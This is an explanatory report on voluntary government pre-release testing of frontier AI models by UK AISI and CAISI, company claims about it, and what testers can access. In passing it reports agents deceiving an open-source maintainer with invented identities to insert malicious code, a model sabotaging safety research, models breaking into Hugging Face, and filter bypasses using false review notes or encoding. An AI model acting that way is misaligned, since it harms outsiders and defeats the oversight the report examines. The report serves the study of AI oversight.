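# Government testing of AI models before release: what it shows about a company's safety practice and how it bears on the decision to release

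## Government testers and the promise to share models before release

Several companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence let government researchers examine new models before the public can use them. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and a centre in the US Department of Commerce do most of this work. The US centre has changed its name twice, and most people know it as CAISI. Neither body is a regulator. They see unreleased models because the companies have agreed to show them, and no known agreement lets either body approve or stop a release.

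Pre-release testing, which many sources call pre-deployment evaluation, is testing of a model by someone outside the company before the public can use it. Companies also test their own models, and they decide whether to release a model, when, to whom and with what protections. A company that learns of a dangerous ability usually has options other than selling the model as it is or scrapping it, such as releasing it to a small group of vetted customers or strengthening the safeguards. Safeguards are protections against misuse, such as trained refusals, filters and account checks. Many large developers have a written safety framework that sets out which protections each level of dangerous capability requires. When they release a major model, they usually publish a system card, also called a model card, which describes the tests and the protections.

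### Why a government tests what it does not regulate

Governments that test products for safety usually set rules for them too, but government testing of AI models began without national standards. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), compares this with car testing, where the US highway safety agency crashes cars into walls, shares the data with the public and sets national standards.

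Part of the reason is expertise. To judge whether a model would help someone make a nerve agent or break into a power company, a tester has to know how people do such things, and governments keep much of that knowledge secret. According to Commerce's announcement of its May 2026 agreements, reprinted as OrangeSlices' *DOC NIST's CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, specialists from across government may join the centre's evaluations, and the agreements allow for testing in classified settings. Developers also frequently hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can find out what the model can do, which may be much more than it does for customers.

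Governments also want early warning. If officials learn early that a model is good at finding software flaws, they have some time to prepare the people who would be harmed. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre works with UK AISI on this preparation, according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). The US Department of Commerce also wants a clear view of where the United States stands in international AI competition, which has little to do with safety. A government can get both the warning and this view from a test even if the company changes nothing about its model.

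Governments also hope that testing will lead the company to change something. Commerce wrote of "driving voluntary product improvements", and the AI Security Institute of findings that strengthen safeguards and help companies make "risk-aware deployment decisions". Advice can work quickly, because a developer who learns of a hole in a filter can patch it before launch without waiting for a regulation, but the tester has no further recourse if the developer disagrees.

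### The two institutes

Both date from the autumn of 2023. The British government created its institute around the time of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, out of a taskforce it had started earlier that year, and placed it in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It tests models before and after release, covering cyber security, the help models give with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, the strength of safeguards, and the influence of AI on people.

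The American testing body has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, set up after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that national security had been used as cover for "censorship and regulations" and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", the trade outlet MeriTalk reported. The centre kept testing models, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* noted in 2026, although it had been widely expected to turn from safety to acceleration. Its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), was in use by 12 October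 2026, when it appeared in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The change probably follows from an order President Trump signed in late September, which told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, 2026).

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the centre a mixed mandate. Its staff are to sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". They are also to examine foreign systems for backdoors, serve as industry's main contact in government, and guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation"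 by other countries. So the people who look for dangers in American models must also defend those models abroad. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) describes a similar tension in the centre's parent department, whose primary mission is economic growth. Some members of Congress have discussed moving the centre to the Department of Energy, War or State for that reason.

Unlike the British list, the American one does not name autonomous behaviour, meaning what a model may do without being asked, although the words "such as" leave room for it. Still, a company that cites a CAISI test is most likely citing a test of how much a malicious person could do with the model, rather than whether the model can be trusted to do what its makers intend.

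The United States is home to most of the leading developers but spends much less than Britain on testing their models. Transformer puts CAISI's funding at about $15m this year, with $10m from Congress and the rest from half of a two-year, $10m loan from a federal technology fund. UK AISI has almost six times the money and more than three times the staff. ABC News puts CAISI's funding at only $10m, about an eighth of the British budget, apparently because it leaves out the loan. Both ratios imply that UK AISI's budget is between $80m and $90m a year.

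Transformer, which argues for a stronger CAISI, observes that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list multiple vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. This is weak evidence about the quality of CAISI's work, because a system card would also list nothing from a tester who reports privately, and Transformer itself describes CAISI's technical staff as among the best in Washington. It is better evidence that outsiders can find out little about what CAISI's staff do.

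Neither body has regulatory powers (whether Parliament should legislate is still debated in Britain), and no statute sets out CAISI's duties. An administration can therefore redirect the centre more or less at will. In April 2026 the White House removed its newly chosen director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and the head of NIST has also been acting director since. In October Reuters reported, citing The Information, that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. Critics told the Associated Press that political pressure could now alter or mute the centre's findings. Others thought that closeness to the president might bring it prominence and funding, and both groups could be right.

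UK AISI has been more stable and is closer to decision-makers. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director, in the post since September 2025, is a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

### From pledges to agreements

The promise to let outsiders test a model before release was vague at first. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, told the White House that they would do internal and external security testing before releasing their systems. They mentioned independent experts but did not commit to using a government tester.

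At the Bletchley Park summit that November, a group of governments and leading developers, again including Meta, backed a statement that governments should have a part in testing the next generation of models before and after release. The statement was not legally binding. China signed the summit's general declaration but did not back the testing statement.

At the Seoul summit of May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Their main promise was to publish a safety framework. Each company would set thresholds beyond which a risk became intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below them. The wording on outside testing was looser. Companies were to consider the results of external evaluations, including those by their home governments, "as appropriate". The strongest commitment therefore depends on a company's own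 judgement that its model is too dangerous.

The first American agreements between a named government tester and named companies came on 29 August 2024, when NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each memorandum set up a framework for the institute to receive "major new models" before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would also do joint research on how to evaluate and reduce risks. The institute planned to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements, working closely with its British counterparts.

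Under President Trump the centre renegotiated both memoranda to match the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI plan. A spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships were continuing under "updated MOUs". In May 2026 the centre announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of participating developers to five. The focus shifted from safety research in the 2024 announcement to national security testing in the 2026 one, but developers still give the centre early access to their models in return for expert findings.

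At the end of September 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies signed the Joint Commitment On Frontier Responsibilities, an agreement that Trump called "morally binding". It calls for the companies to bring in external auditors to check their controls, a separate promise from sharing models with a government. TechSpot reported that the companies can apparently choose the auditors themselves and need not publish the findings.

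### What is public about the terms

Most of what the public knows about the American agreements comes from short announcements. The OpenAI and Anthropic agreements are memoranda of understanding, which usually record what two parties intend and give neither much to enforce in court. For the other three companies, Commerce used only the word "agreements". The announcements of 2024 and 2026 give no duration, no procedure for withdrawing and no rules on confidentiality. They do not define a major new model or set a minimum time between sharing one and releasing it. Under the published wording, a company that shared a model the week before launch would have kept its promise. Nothing suggests that the signatories intended this, but the announcements give readers almost no standard for judging whether a company has broken its agreement.

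Later in May, the department took down the part of its website that described the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and gave no explanation, Transformer reported.

The July 2025 memorandum between OpenAI and the UK government, which covers cooperation well beyond testing, is also, by its own terms, voluntary and not legally binding.

Participation is voluntary, and the testers cannot veto a release. Even Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, which created a voluntary window of up to 30 days for officials to assess certain models, disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The US government has other ways to stop a release. That same month it used export controls to effectively take two Anthropic models off the market, and CAISI's evaluations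 seem to have had little to do with it.

### Who takes part

MeriTalk reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. The total includes assessments made after release, and one model can go through several evaluations, so readers cannot infer from it how many models the centre saw in time to affect a launch. UK AISI gives a count of systems instead. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 drew on two years of testing and more than 30 AI systems, but it also does not separate tests before release from those after.

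In June 2026 Meta was the only major US developer without an agreement to submit new models to CAISI, according to a New York Times report that Quartz (2026) summarised, and officials were pressing it to join. A Meta spokesperson said that the company was working through the details and hoped to sign soon. Meta had released its latest model, Muse Spark, two months earlier. It had joined the White House pledge and the Bletchley statement in 2023, but those general promises had not yet led to an agreement with CAISI.

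No Chinese developer has a known agreement with either institute. CAISI still evaluates Chinese models, because companies such as DeepSeek and Z.ai publish their weights (the numerical parameters that make a model run) for anyone to download. NIST lists evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which came out that June. Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, was one of the sixteen signatories at Seoul. Testers need no one's consent to evaluate published weights, and they can publish the results without damaging a relationship they depend on for access. But the evaluation starts after the developer has decided to release the model, and the developer cannot recall the weights once they are public.

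## What companies claim, and what would make testing count as oversight

The published agreements give outsiders little to go on, so most people learn about pre-release testing from what the companies write about it. Those statements vary a good deal in strength, and a phrase like "external testing" can cover any of them. From weakest to strongest, a company might claim that

1. it shared the model with the testers;
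2. the testers found problems;
3. it fixed the problems;
4. the testers checked the fixes;
5. the testers judged the model fit for release.

Companies often say that they shared a model with government testers and fixed the flaws the testers found. A company can do both without anyone's help, and it is usually the best source on whether it did. Only the testers can say whether a fix worked or whether they thought the model should be released. Companies rarely claim that the testers checked a fix, and none seems to claim that a government tester judged its model fit for release, although many casual readers probably conclude that one did.

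### What companies say about government testing

According to the published terms, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI promised CAISI in May 2026 only that they would share models. Companies already get some credit for sharing. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's "Transparency Hub", a set of web pages on how the company is meeting its voluntary commitments, lists work with UK AISI and CAISI "for independent testing". The entry refers readers to the Seoul commitments and the G7's code of conduct for AI developers, and it would read the same whatever the testers had found.

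System cards can be more informative than a statement that an outsider had access to the model, because they can include the outsider's results. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported UK AISI's tests on a cyber range (a simulated computer network for practising attacks) alongside five evaluations of its own, and concluded that the model was better at hacking than Opus 4.8 but worse than Mythos 5. The conclusion is still Anthropic's, and it is about how capable the model is, which is a separate question from whether to release it.

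The closest thing to an outside verdict comes from METR, a nonprofit with no government role that measures what AI models can do on their own. In the system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model remained well below its human engineers at automated AI research, and added that METR's testing "was consistent with this conclusion". Anthropic called its judgement on another risk, that the model could help design novel biological or chemical weapons, much less clear than for earlier models, and in its summary it cited no outside agreement with that judgement.

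Anthropic has also published findings that count against it. According to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic's own card included UK AISI's finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, meaning that it worked against attempts to test and evaluate AI. Anthropic still released the model, which may have been the right decision, since seven times a very low rate can still be low. But readers can't tell from a ratio how much sabotage would have been too much for release.

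OpenAI's claims about its most recent large release are broader. In the summary of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company wrote that the model resists jailbreaks (requests worded to get a model to give help it should refuse) much better than its predecessor, and that it knows this partly from "rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing and remediation". OpenAI is claiming to have found and fixed problems, but "external" could mean a government institute, a hired firm or both. It names one commercial partner, Gray Swan, for a related kind of test. The British government has confirmed that UK AISI tested Astra before release, but OpenAI's sentence doesn't include what UK AISI found.

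Companies don't always cite government testing when they defend themselves. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic responded by citing its own tests for dangerous abilities and its own safety framework, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

### Two announcements from September 2025

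On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an unusually detailed account of their work with the two institutes. A passage from each shows what a careful reader can and cannot learn from such claims.

The strongest claim in OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) is that, in UK AISI's view, the protections against biological misuse in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent "were substantially strengthened over the course of the collaboration". ChatGPT Agent is a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer.

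The work behind that sentence ran from May 2025 through the release of both products that summer. UK AISI attacked prototypes of the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and UK AISI attacked again. The two teams met about once a week. The testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly any forbidden request, and produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Some reports led OpenAI to change the product, some to change how it enforced its policies, and some to train the filters further. OpenAI didn't say whether every report led to a change.

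The testing was repeated, so the testers saw later versions, and this passage at least suggests that they checked the fixes. But "strengthened" means only that the safeguards were stronger than in May. It does not mean that they were strong enough, and UK AISI could believe they had improved while still thinking that nobody should release the system.

Near the end of the work, the testers could still find universal attacks, but only with sophisticated techniques that set off many warnings in the moderation system. OpenAI inferred that anyone developing such an attack would probably attract attention and lose their account. This is reasonable up to a point, but OpenAI had switched off account bans during the tests so that the testers could keep working. The tests therefore did not include the protection it relied on for the remaining risk. An attacker with a single account would probably get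 caught, but it is less clear what would happen to one who spread the attempts over fifty accounts.

OpenAI also wrote that it was not "tying this to an individual launch". It presented this as an advantage, arguing that continuing work finds more than a single test before release. But this also makes the results hard to cite as a reason for any particular release. The American half of the announcement has a similar limit, because although CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent and used it to learn how the system worked, the two flaws OpenAI describes were found by attacking the product after launch.

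Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes government testing of the company's classifiers, the separate filters that check conversations for harmful content. The testers found they could get past the filters entirely by adding notes to a request, such as a false statement that a human had already reviewed it. Anthropic wrote, "We have patched these vulnerabilities".

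Anthropic said here that the testers found a problem and the company fixed it. It did not claim that the testers had confirmed the fix, though they may well have tried the attack again, since Anthropic kept giving them its latest systems. The kind of fix also matters. A patch stops a known attack and perhaps close variants. Anthropic went further with another attack, which disguised harmful exchanges by encoding them, and rebuilt its safeguard architecture to address the whole class of weakness. The testers had also recently used an automated system to produce a universal jailbreak. Anthropic wrote only that it was using the result to improve its safeguards, so that weakness was apparently still unfixed.

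Anthropic reported that the testers found weaknesses "both before and after deployment" but didn't say which were found when, so readers can't tell which ones customers could have exploited. Neither company said that a test had delayed a launch or changed its terms, or that either institute had judged a model fit for release.

### What the testers say

The testers describe their work in modest terms. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says the work is meant to help governments understand the risks of AI and to help developers make their systems more secure. The institute also welcomed the two company posts and referred readers to them. NIST described CAISI's part as identifying security issues and improving how people measure AI security. In early 2024, UK AISI had already said that its tests were not comprehensive and that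 it did not aim to designate any system as safe.

The institute has also said when it could not check a fix. In 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and in six hours developed a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that UK AISI could not verify how well the final version held up, because the version it had contained a configuration problem. The public record therefore supports the claims that OpenAI shared the model, that the testers found a serious problem and that OpenAI responded. A company could truthfully describe these events as "external testing and remediation", even though the record contains no outside evidence that the response worked.

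Some of the institute's caveats are reasons to interpret alarming results as carefully as reassuring ones. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the institute measured GPT-5.5's hacking ability in controlled tests that do not necessarily reflect what ordinary users can get, and its simulated networks had no active defenders.

In 2024, METR corrected some people's belief that it officially oversaw all the leading AI companies and would tell the world if it saw anything really concerning. It said that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude had not been an audit. The work "was all under NDA" (a non-disclosure agreement), and METR had lacked the access for a proper evaluation. It worried about accidentally "safety-washing" the companies by giving them a reputation for safety that its work could not support. It also thought that the companies'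 reluctance to share access and information limited outside evaluation more than its own shortage of staff did. METR now works far more closely with some of the companies. A government institute is even easier to mistake for an overseer because it belongs to a government.

### Models that reached the testers late or not at all

Even the weakest claim, that a company shared a model, should include the date it did so. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card, explaining that the release was experimental. A short card followed in mid-April and a fuller one on 28 April, which mentioned outside testers but named none. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter from the campaign group PauseAI UK accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google told Time that it was keeping them and that UK AISI had been among the model's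 testers, but confirmed that the institute had received the model only after release.

The lawmakers had a stronger case on openness than on testing. The Seoul text was loosely worded on outside evaluations, but it asked companies to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders take part in assessing risk. Google had gone five months without doing that for this model. Its practice has since changed: it announced in November 2025 that UK AISI had had early access to Gemini 3, expanded its research partnership with the institute the next month, and signed an agreement with CAISI in 2026.

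Anthropic had more to show than most companies, but it released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to UK AISI, although American testers did get it, the Financial Times reported. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the newspaper called this the first time a major model had been kept from the institute before launch. That claim is hard to reconcile with what Google had said about Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic gave no public reason for its decision. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that the decision worried people in Whitehall and at the institute.

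Only vetted customers could use Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic describes it as the same model as Fable 5.1, which it put on general release that day with stricter safeguards. The gap therefore concerned a model that anyone could use, at least behind those safeguards.

Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British until American officials had examined them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which had launched on 22 September. A senior US official told Politico that this "has been our policy with every new frontier model". If so, the policy had not stopped UK AISI from testing GPT-6 Astra before its release at the start of the month, though American officials may have finished examining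 Astra early. The policy might also explain Mythos 5.1, but nobody involved has said so.

Within weeks, the US government reversed its position, and American developers could again give Britain early access to their models without going against the administration, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*. A company's promise to share models with UK AISI thus depends on the willingness of both the company and the White House.

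### Five conditions for oversight

Testing becomes oversight when it can constrain the company as well as inform it. That takes five things.

The tester needs enough access to find what a determined attacker could find, or what the company already knows. The tester also has to be independent of the company, and that independence depends on who pays, who chooses the tester and who can end the arrangement.

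Someone must then set the standard before the results are known. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that in conventional risk management, an organisation sets its criteria at the planning stage and later weighs the risk against these "pre-established criteria". The order matters because a company that sees the result first can nearly always find a reason to call it tolerable, especially when a launch date is approaching.

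Missing the standard must have a consequence that the company cannot waive, and there must be a public account that others can check. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) list what that account should contain, including the exact version tested, the permitted and excluded uses, the safeguards the test covered and whatever the testers left out. They would require a fresh review before applying a finding to an updated model. The claim "UK AISI tested our model" hardly counts as a finding by that measure, because it gives none of these details.

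Older industries meet these conditions to different degrees. The table describes American practice.

| Condition | Drug approval | Aircraft certification | Audit of a listed company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The maker submits its trial data; inspectors can visit trial sites and factories | The regulator can demand design data and flight tests | The auditor can examine the books and question managers |
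| Independence | Government reviewers decide, though industry fees fund much of their work | The government decides, but delegates many checks to the manufacturer's employees | The company pays the auditor; the law limits what else the auditor may sell it |
| Standard | Substantial evidence that the drug works, and benefits that outweigh the risks | Published airworthiness rules | Published accounting and auditing standards |
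| Consequence | The maker cannot sell the drug | Airlines cannot carry passengers in the aircraft | The auditor can refuse a clean opinion, which may cut the company off from investors |
| Public account | The regulator publishes its reviews of approved drugs | The certificate is public; most design data stay secret | The opinion appears with the accounts; the working papers stay private |

None of these systems is fully independent of the companies it oversees. The Food and Drug Administration does not run the trials that it judges, and auditors take money from the companies they audit. So oversight would still be possible when an AI company does most of its own testing. All three systems hold companies to a standard they did not write for themselves, with real consequences for missing it.

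Meeting the conditions on paper is not enough either. Boeing's 737 MAX went through full certification with software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development, but the officials who decided what pilots had to learn about the aircraft did not know this. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived those officials. The regulator had also handed many of the checks to Boeing's own employees, some of whom told investigators that they felt pressure from managers. Two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

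Access and independence had both weakened, but the certificate kept its full authority, which was one reason airlines and passengers trusted the aircraft. Governments could still act once they knew, and they grounded the MAX around the world. In the United States it stayed grounded for about twenty months.

Voluntary testing sometimes gives testers very good access to AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic both gave them versions of their models without the usual protections, along with private details of how the safeguards work. UK AISI and CAISI are also more financially independent than any auditor, since taxpayers pay for them. Their weakness is that a company can choose not to send them its next model.

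The other three conditions are further from being met. Safety frameworks set thresholds in advance, but each company writes its own framework, can revise it, and decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. The testers' results are not binding. Transformer wrote of CAISI that nobody in the federal government or at the companies is "legally obliged to listen to them". Much of the public account of the testing comes from the company being tested.

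### Whether voluntary testing is worth having anyway

The companies and the institutes think that this testing plainly counts as oversight, and they have evidence. UK AISI made a dozen or more reports on OpenAI's biological safeguards, which also went through over 5,000 hours of other testing, so the institute was probably finding things that OpenAI would otherwise have missed. Anthropic had daily contact with the testers during critical phases, and OpenAI fixed the flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one business day.

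Companies may also be more candid with testers who cannot punish them, though neither company puts the argument quite this way. Anthropic gave government testers its own records of known weaknesses and let them see the scores that its filters assigned to each attack. If every document might end up in an enforcement action, a company would have more reason to fear sharing such material, and lawyers would read it first. This concern is real but not decisive, because a regulator can also require disclosure. Drug companies hand over their trial data, including the embarrassing parts, because they cannot sell the drug otherwise.

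Testing also gives the government early warning of what new models can do. In April 2026 UK AISI reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete its 32-step simulated attack on a network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Officials planning the country's defences would rather learn this from their own staff than from the company selling the model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that it would be good if the United States could do what UK AISI does. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent", which suggests that he thinks the tests are useful.

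Critics mostly accept that the testers find real flaws, but they object to what the arrangement lets companies claim. When OpenAI first promised early access to the American institute, Schwartz, in *Will OpenAI sharing future AI models early with the government*, observed that a government "stamp of approval" would help the company win trust, and warned that its lobbying over the rules could undermine the purpose of sharing models early. The institutes give no such stamp, but a company still gains some trust by sharing its model, almost regardless of how the model performs. A company that expected an awkward result could withhold the model and face only a few days of bad press. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this with Mythos 5.1, but nothing in the arrangement would have prevented it.

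Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, concluded that an institute relying on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth", and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. Kalkar and colleagues argue more generally that companies "largely control and dictate the evaluation process", including who tests, what the tests cover and what the public hears, and that the practice depends on the goodwill of a few firms. They fear that testing on the companies' terms will come to seem normal and that policymakers will build on it. Two of the four authors' organisations work on independent evaluation and might gain from a mandate, but the description fits the record of the past two years reasonably well.

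The two sides differ mainly over what voluntary testing leads to. It might train the staff and develop the methods that a later law would need, but it might also make such a law look unnecessary. The companies say they want more than the present arrangement. OpenAI argues in *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems and should strengthen CAISI to do it. Anthropic (2026) proposed in a June policy framework that developers be required to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, engage external evaluators, disclose the results and be accountable to government. A law on those lines could supply the consequence and the public account that are now missing, but it would do little for independence if each company could choose its own evaluator.

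## What testers are given and what is left out

When a company says it shared a model with a government tester, it may have provided only a login, or it may also have provided a copy without safeguards, the model's private reasoning and records of the company's own failed tests. UK AISI works with whatever companies agree to provide, because it relies on their goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*).

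*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) surveys published evaluation reports, standards and research to find out what outside testers get and what they need. It concludes that testers usually get limited access to the model, limited information about it, and days rather than weeks to do the work. The survey covers only public material, so some private arrangements may be more generous.

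### The model and its variants

Nearly every tester can at least send the model requests and read its answers, which researchers call black-box access. This is enough to find many jailbreaks and the more obvious dangerous abilities. Testers can work better through a special connection than through the product customers use, because commercial limits on the number of requests can leave them with too few runs for a reliable result.

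When a model refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen, testers learn little about what it knows, because it may lack the knowledge or may only be following its training. Developers can settle the question by giving testers a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, and by switching off the filters around it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reduced protections for the government institutes, and the results show roughly what someone could get from a model by stealing or jailbreaking it.

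Most leading models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and customers often see only a summary. A tester who can read the full text can better distinguish a model that could not do a task from one that failed on purpose. Companies give testers access to this text less consistently than they give access to ordinary queries, though METR has had it for some OpenAI models. The text is an incomplete record of how the model reaches its answer, so finding a plan to deceive in it is stronger evidence than finding none.

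Testers can learn more if they see the probabilities behind the answers. A model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next word and then picking one. Suppose it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving a particular dangerous answer. A tester who asks a thousand times has about a 90% chance of never seeing that answer, but could calculate its likelihood directly from the probabilities. Companies have sometimes shared these numbers, but not routinely.

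Fine-tuning means training the model further on examples the tester chooses. It can bring out abilities the model has but does not normally show, so it gives testers a better idea of the most the model could do. Companies have occasionally let testers do this. Such testing matters most for models that customers can fine-tune or download, since an attacker could also fine-tune them after release.

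White-box access, the deepest form of access, lets testers examine the model's internal workings. They can read its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a request, to look for signs of deception that don't appear in its answers. They can also use gradients, which measure how the output would change if the weights changed slightly. A company can allow all of this on its own servers without giving anyone a copy of the weights. But Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box testing on a closed commercial model.

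Whatever access testers have, their results apply to the version they tested, and a company may go on training the model and adjusting its filters until shortly before launch. Early checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training, are useful because a tester with several can see when an ability appeared. But the public gets the final version, and testers do not always have a working version of it, as UK AISI found with GPT-5.5.

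A company's own published tests may also cover a different model from the one it releases. When Google updated Deep Think, a version of Gemini built for harder reasoning, journalists asked whether it had published new risk evaluations. According to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Google replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. It later added that further tests had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after that, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a new model card, and Model Republic inferred that the updated Deep Think had been running on 3.1 Pro from the start. If so, Google had spent a week referring users to published tests of a different model.

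### Tools and agent software

Many customers now use models as agents, which run code, browse the web and work on a task for hours. The software that connects a model to its tools can greatly affect how well the model performs. A tester who receives only the model has to build this software, and a poor version will make the model look less capable than it is. The company can tell testers which tools the product will have with little effort and without revealing much. The design of its own agent software is more sensitive, and Charnock and colleagues put it in their most generous category of disclosure.

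UK AISI's tests in July 2026 show how much tools can matter. The institute gave agents powered by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol internet access and disabled the companies' filters for hacking requests. Over four days it ran 122 tests and recorded 19 unauthorised actions in ten of them, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented false identities and tried to persuade one maintainer to approve the code.

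The attempt failed, and the institute found no harm to anyone outside. A tester with only a chat window would have missed this behaviour, since the model would have had nobody to deceive except the tester. But realistic access also makes tests more dangerous. In this case, strangers became part of an experiment without knowing it. eWeek notes that if Britain ever requires testing by law, it will have to decide whether the requirement covers only the model or the whole agent, with its tools, passwords and permissions.

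### What the company already knows

A company has usually run hundreds of its own tests before outside testers start. If it shares them, the outside testers can skip what the company has already tested well and focus on what it tested badly. The most limited form of disclosure is answering yes-or-no questions. For example, OpenAI once formally assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Such an assurance is useful because giving a false one would be a serious matter if it came out, but METR could not check it. A fuller disclosure describes how the company ran each test and how certain it is of the result.

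Complete transcripts are even more useful. A model can score badly on a test of dangerous ability because it lacks the ability or because the company set up the test poorly, and only someone who reads the model's attempts can tell which. Few companies let outsiders read everything, although Anthropic did share its records of known weaknesses.

Companies guard their training data more closely. A tester who knew how much of it dealt with virology or software exploits could predict where the model might be dangerous and test those areas. Testers would also benefit from knowing whether the data included the test questions, since a model can repeat a memorised answer without much skill. Charnock and colleagues found that no leading company had disclosed more than the basics, such as which topics and sources it excluded.

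AI companies often publish the main documents describing how they want their models to behave, such as OpenAI's "Model Spec" and Anthropic's "constitution". Anyone can check whether a model follows the published rules, but it is much harder to check whether the company also trained it on others, such as an instruction to favour the company's interests on some subject, or whether the training rewarded something that nobody intended. Testers can't do this well without the training examples and the methods used to score the model's answers.

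### Models that never reach the public

Testing before release may not cover a model while a company uses it only internally. A company can use a new model for months to write code or do research before offering it to customers, and it may never offer it at all. The American agreements of 2024 provided for access before and after public release, so a company could reasonably interpret them as leaving out a model that only its own staff use.

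The gap matters because an internal model can still act on the outside world if staff connect it to the internet, and it may be more capable than any model on sale. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) linked the attack partly to an unreleased model.

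The US review that began in 2026 may restrict how a company uses its own model while officials test it. Fortune, citing Axios, reported that companies would keep models under review in high-security environments with detailed logs, and that "employees would be limited from accessing models". But the restriction would begin only when the review did, and by then staff might have been using the model for some time.

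### Three levels of access

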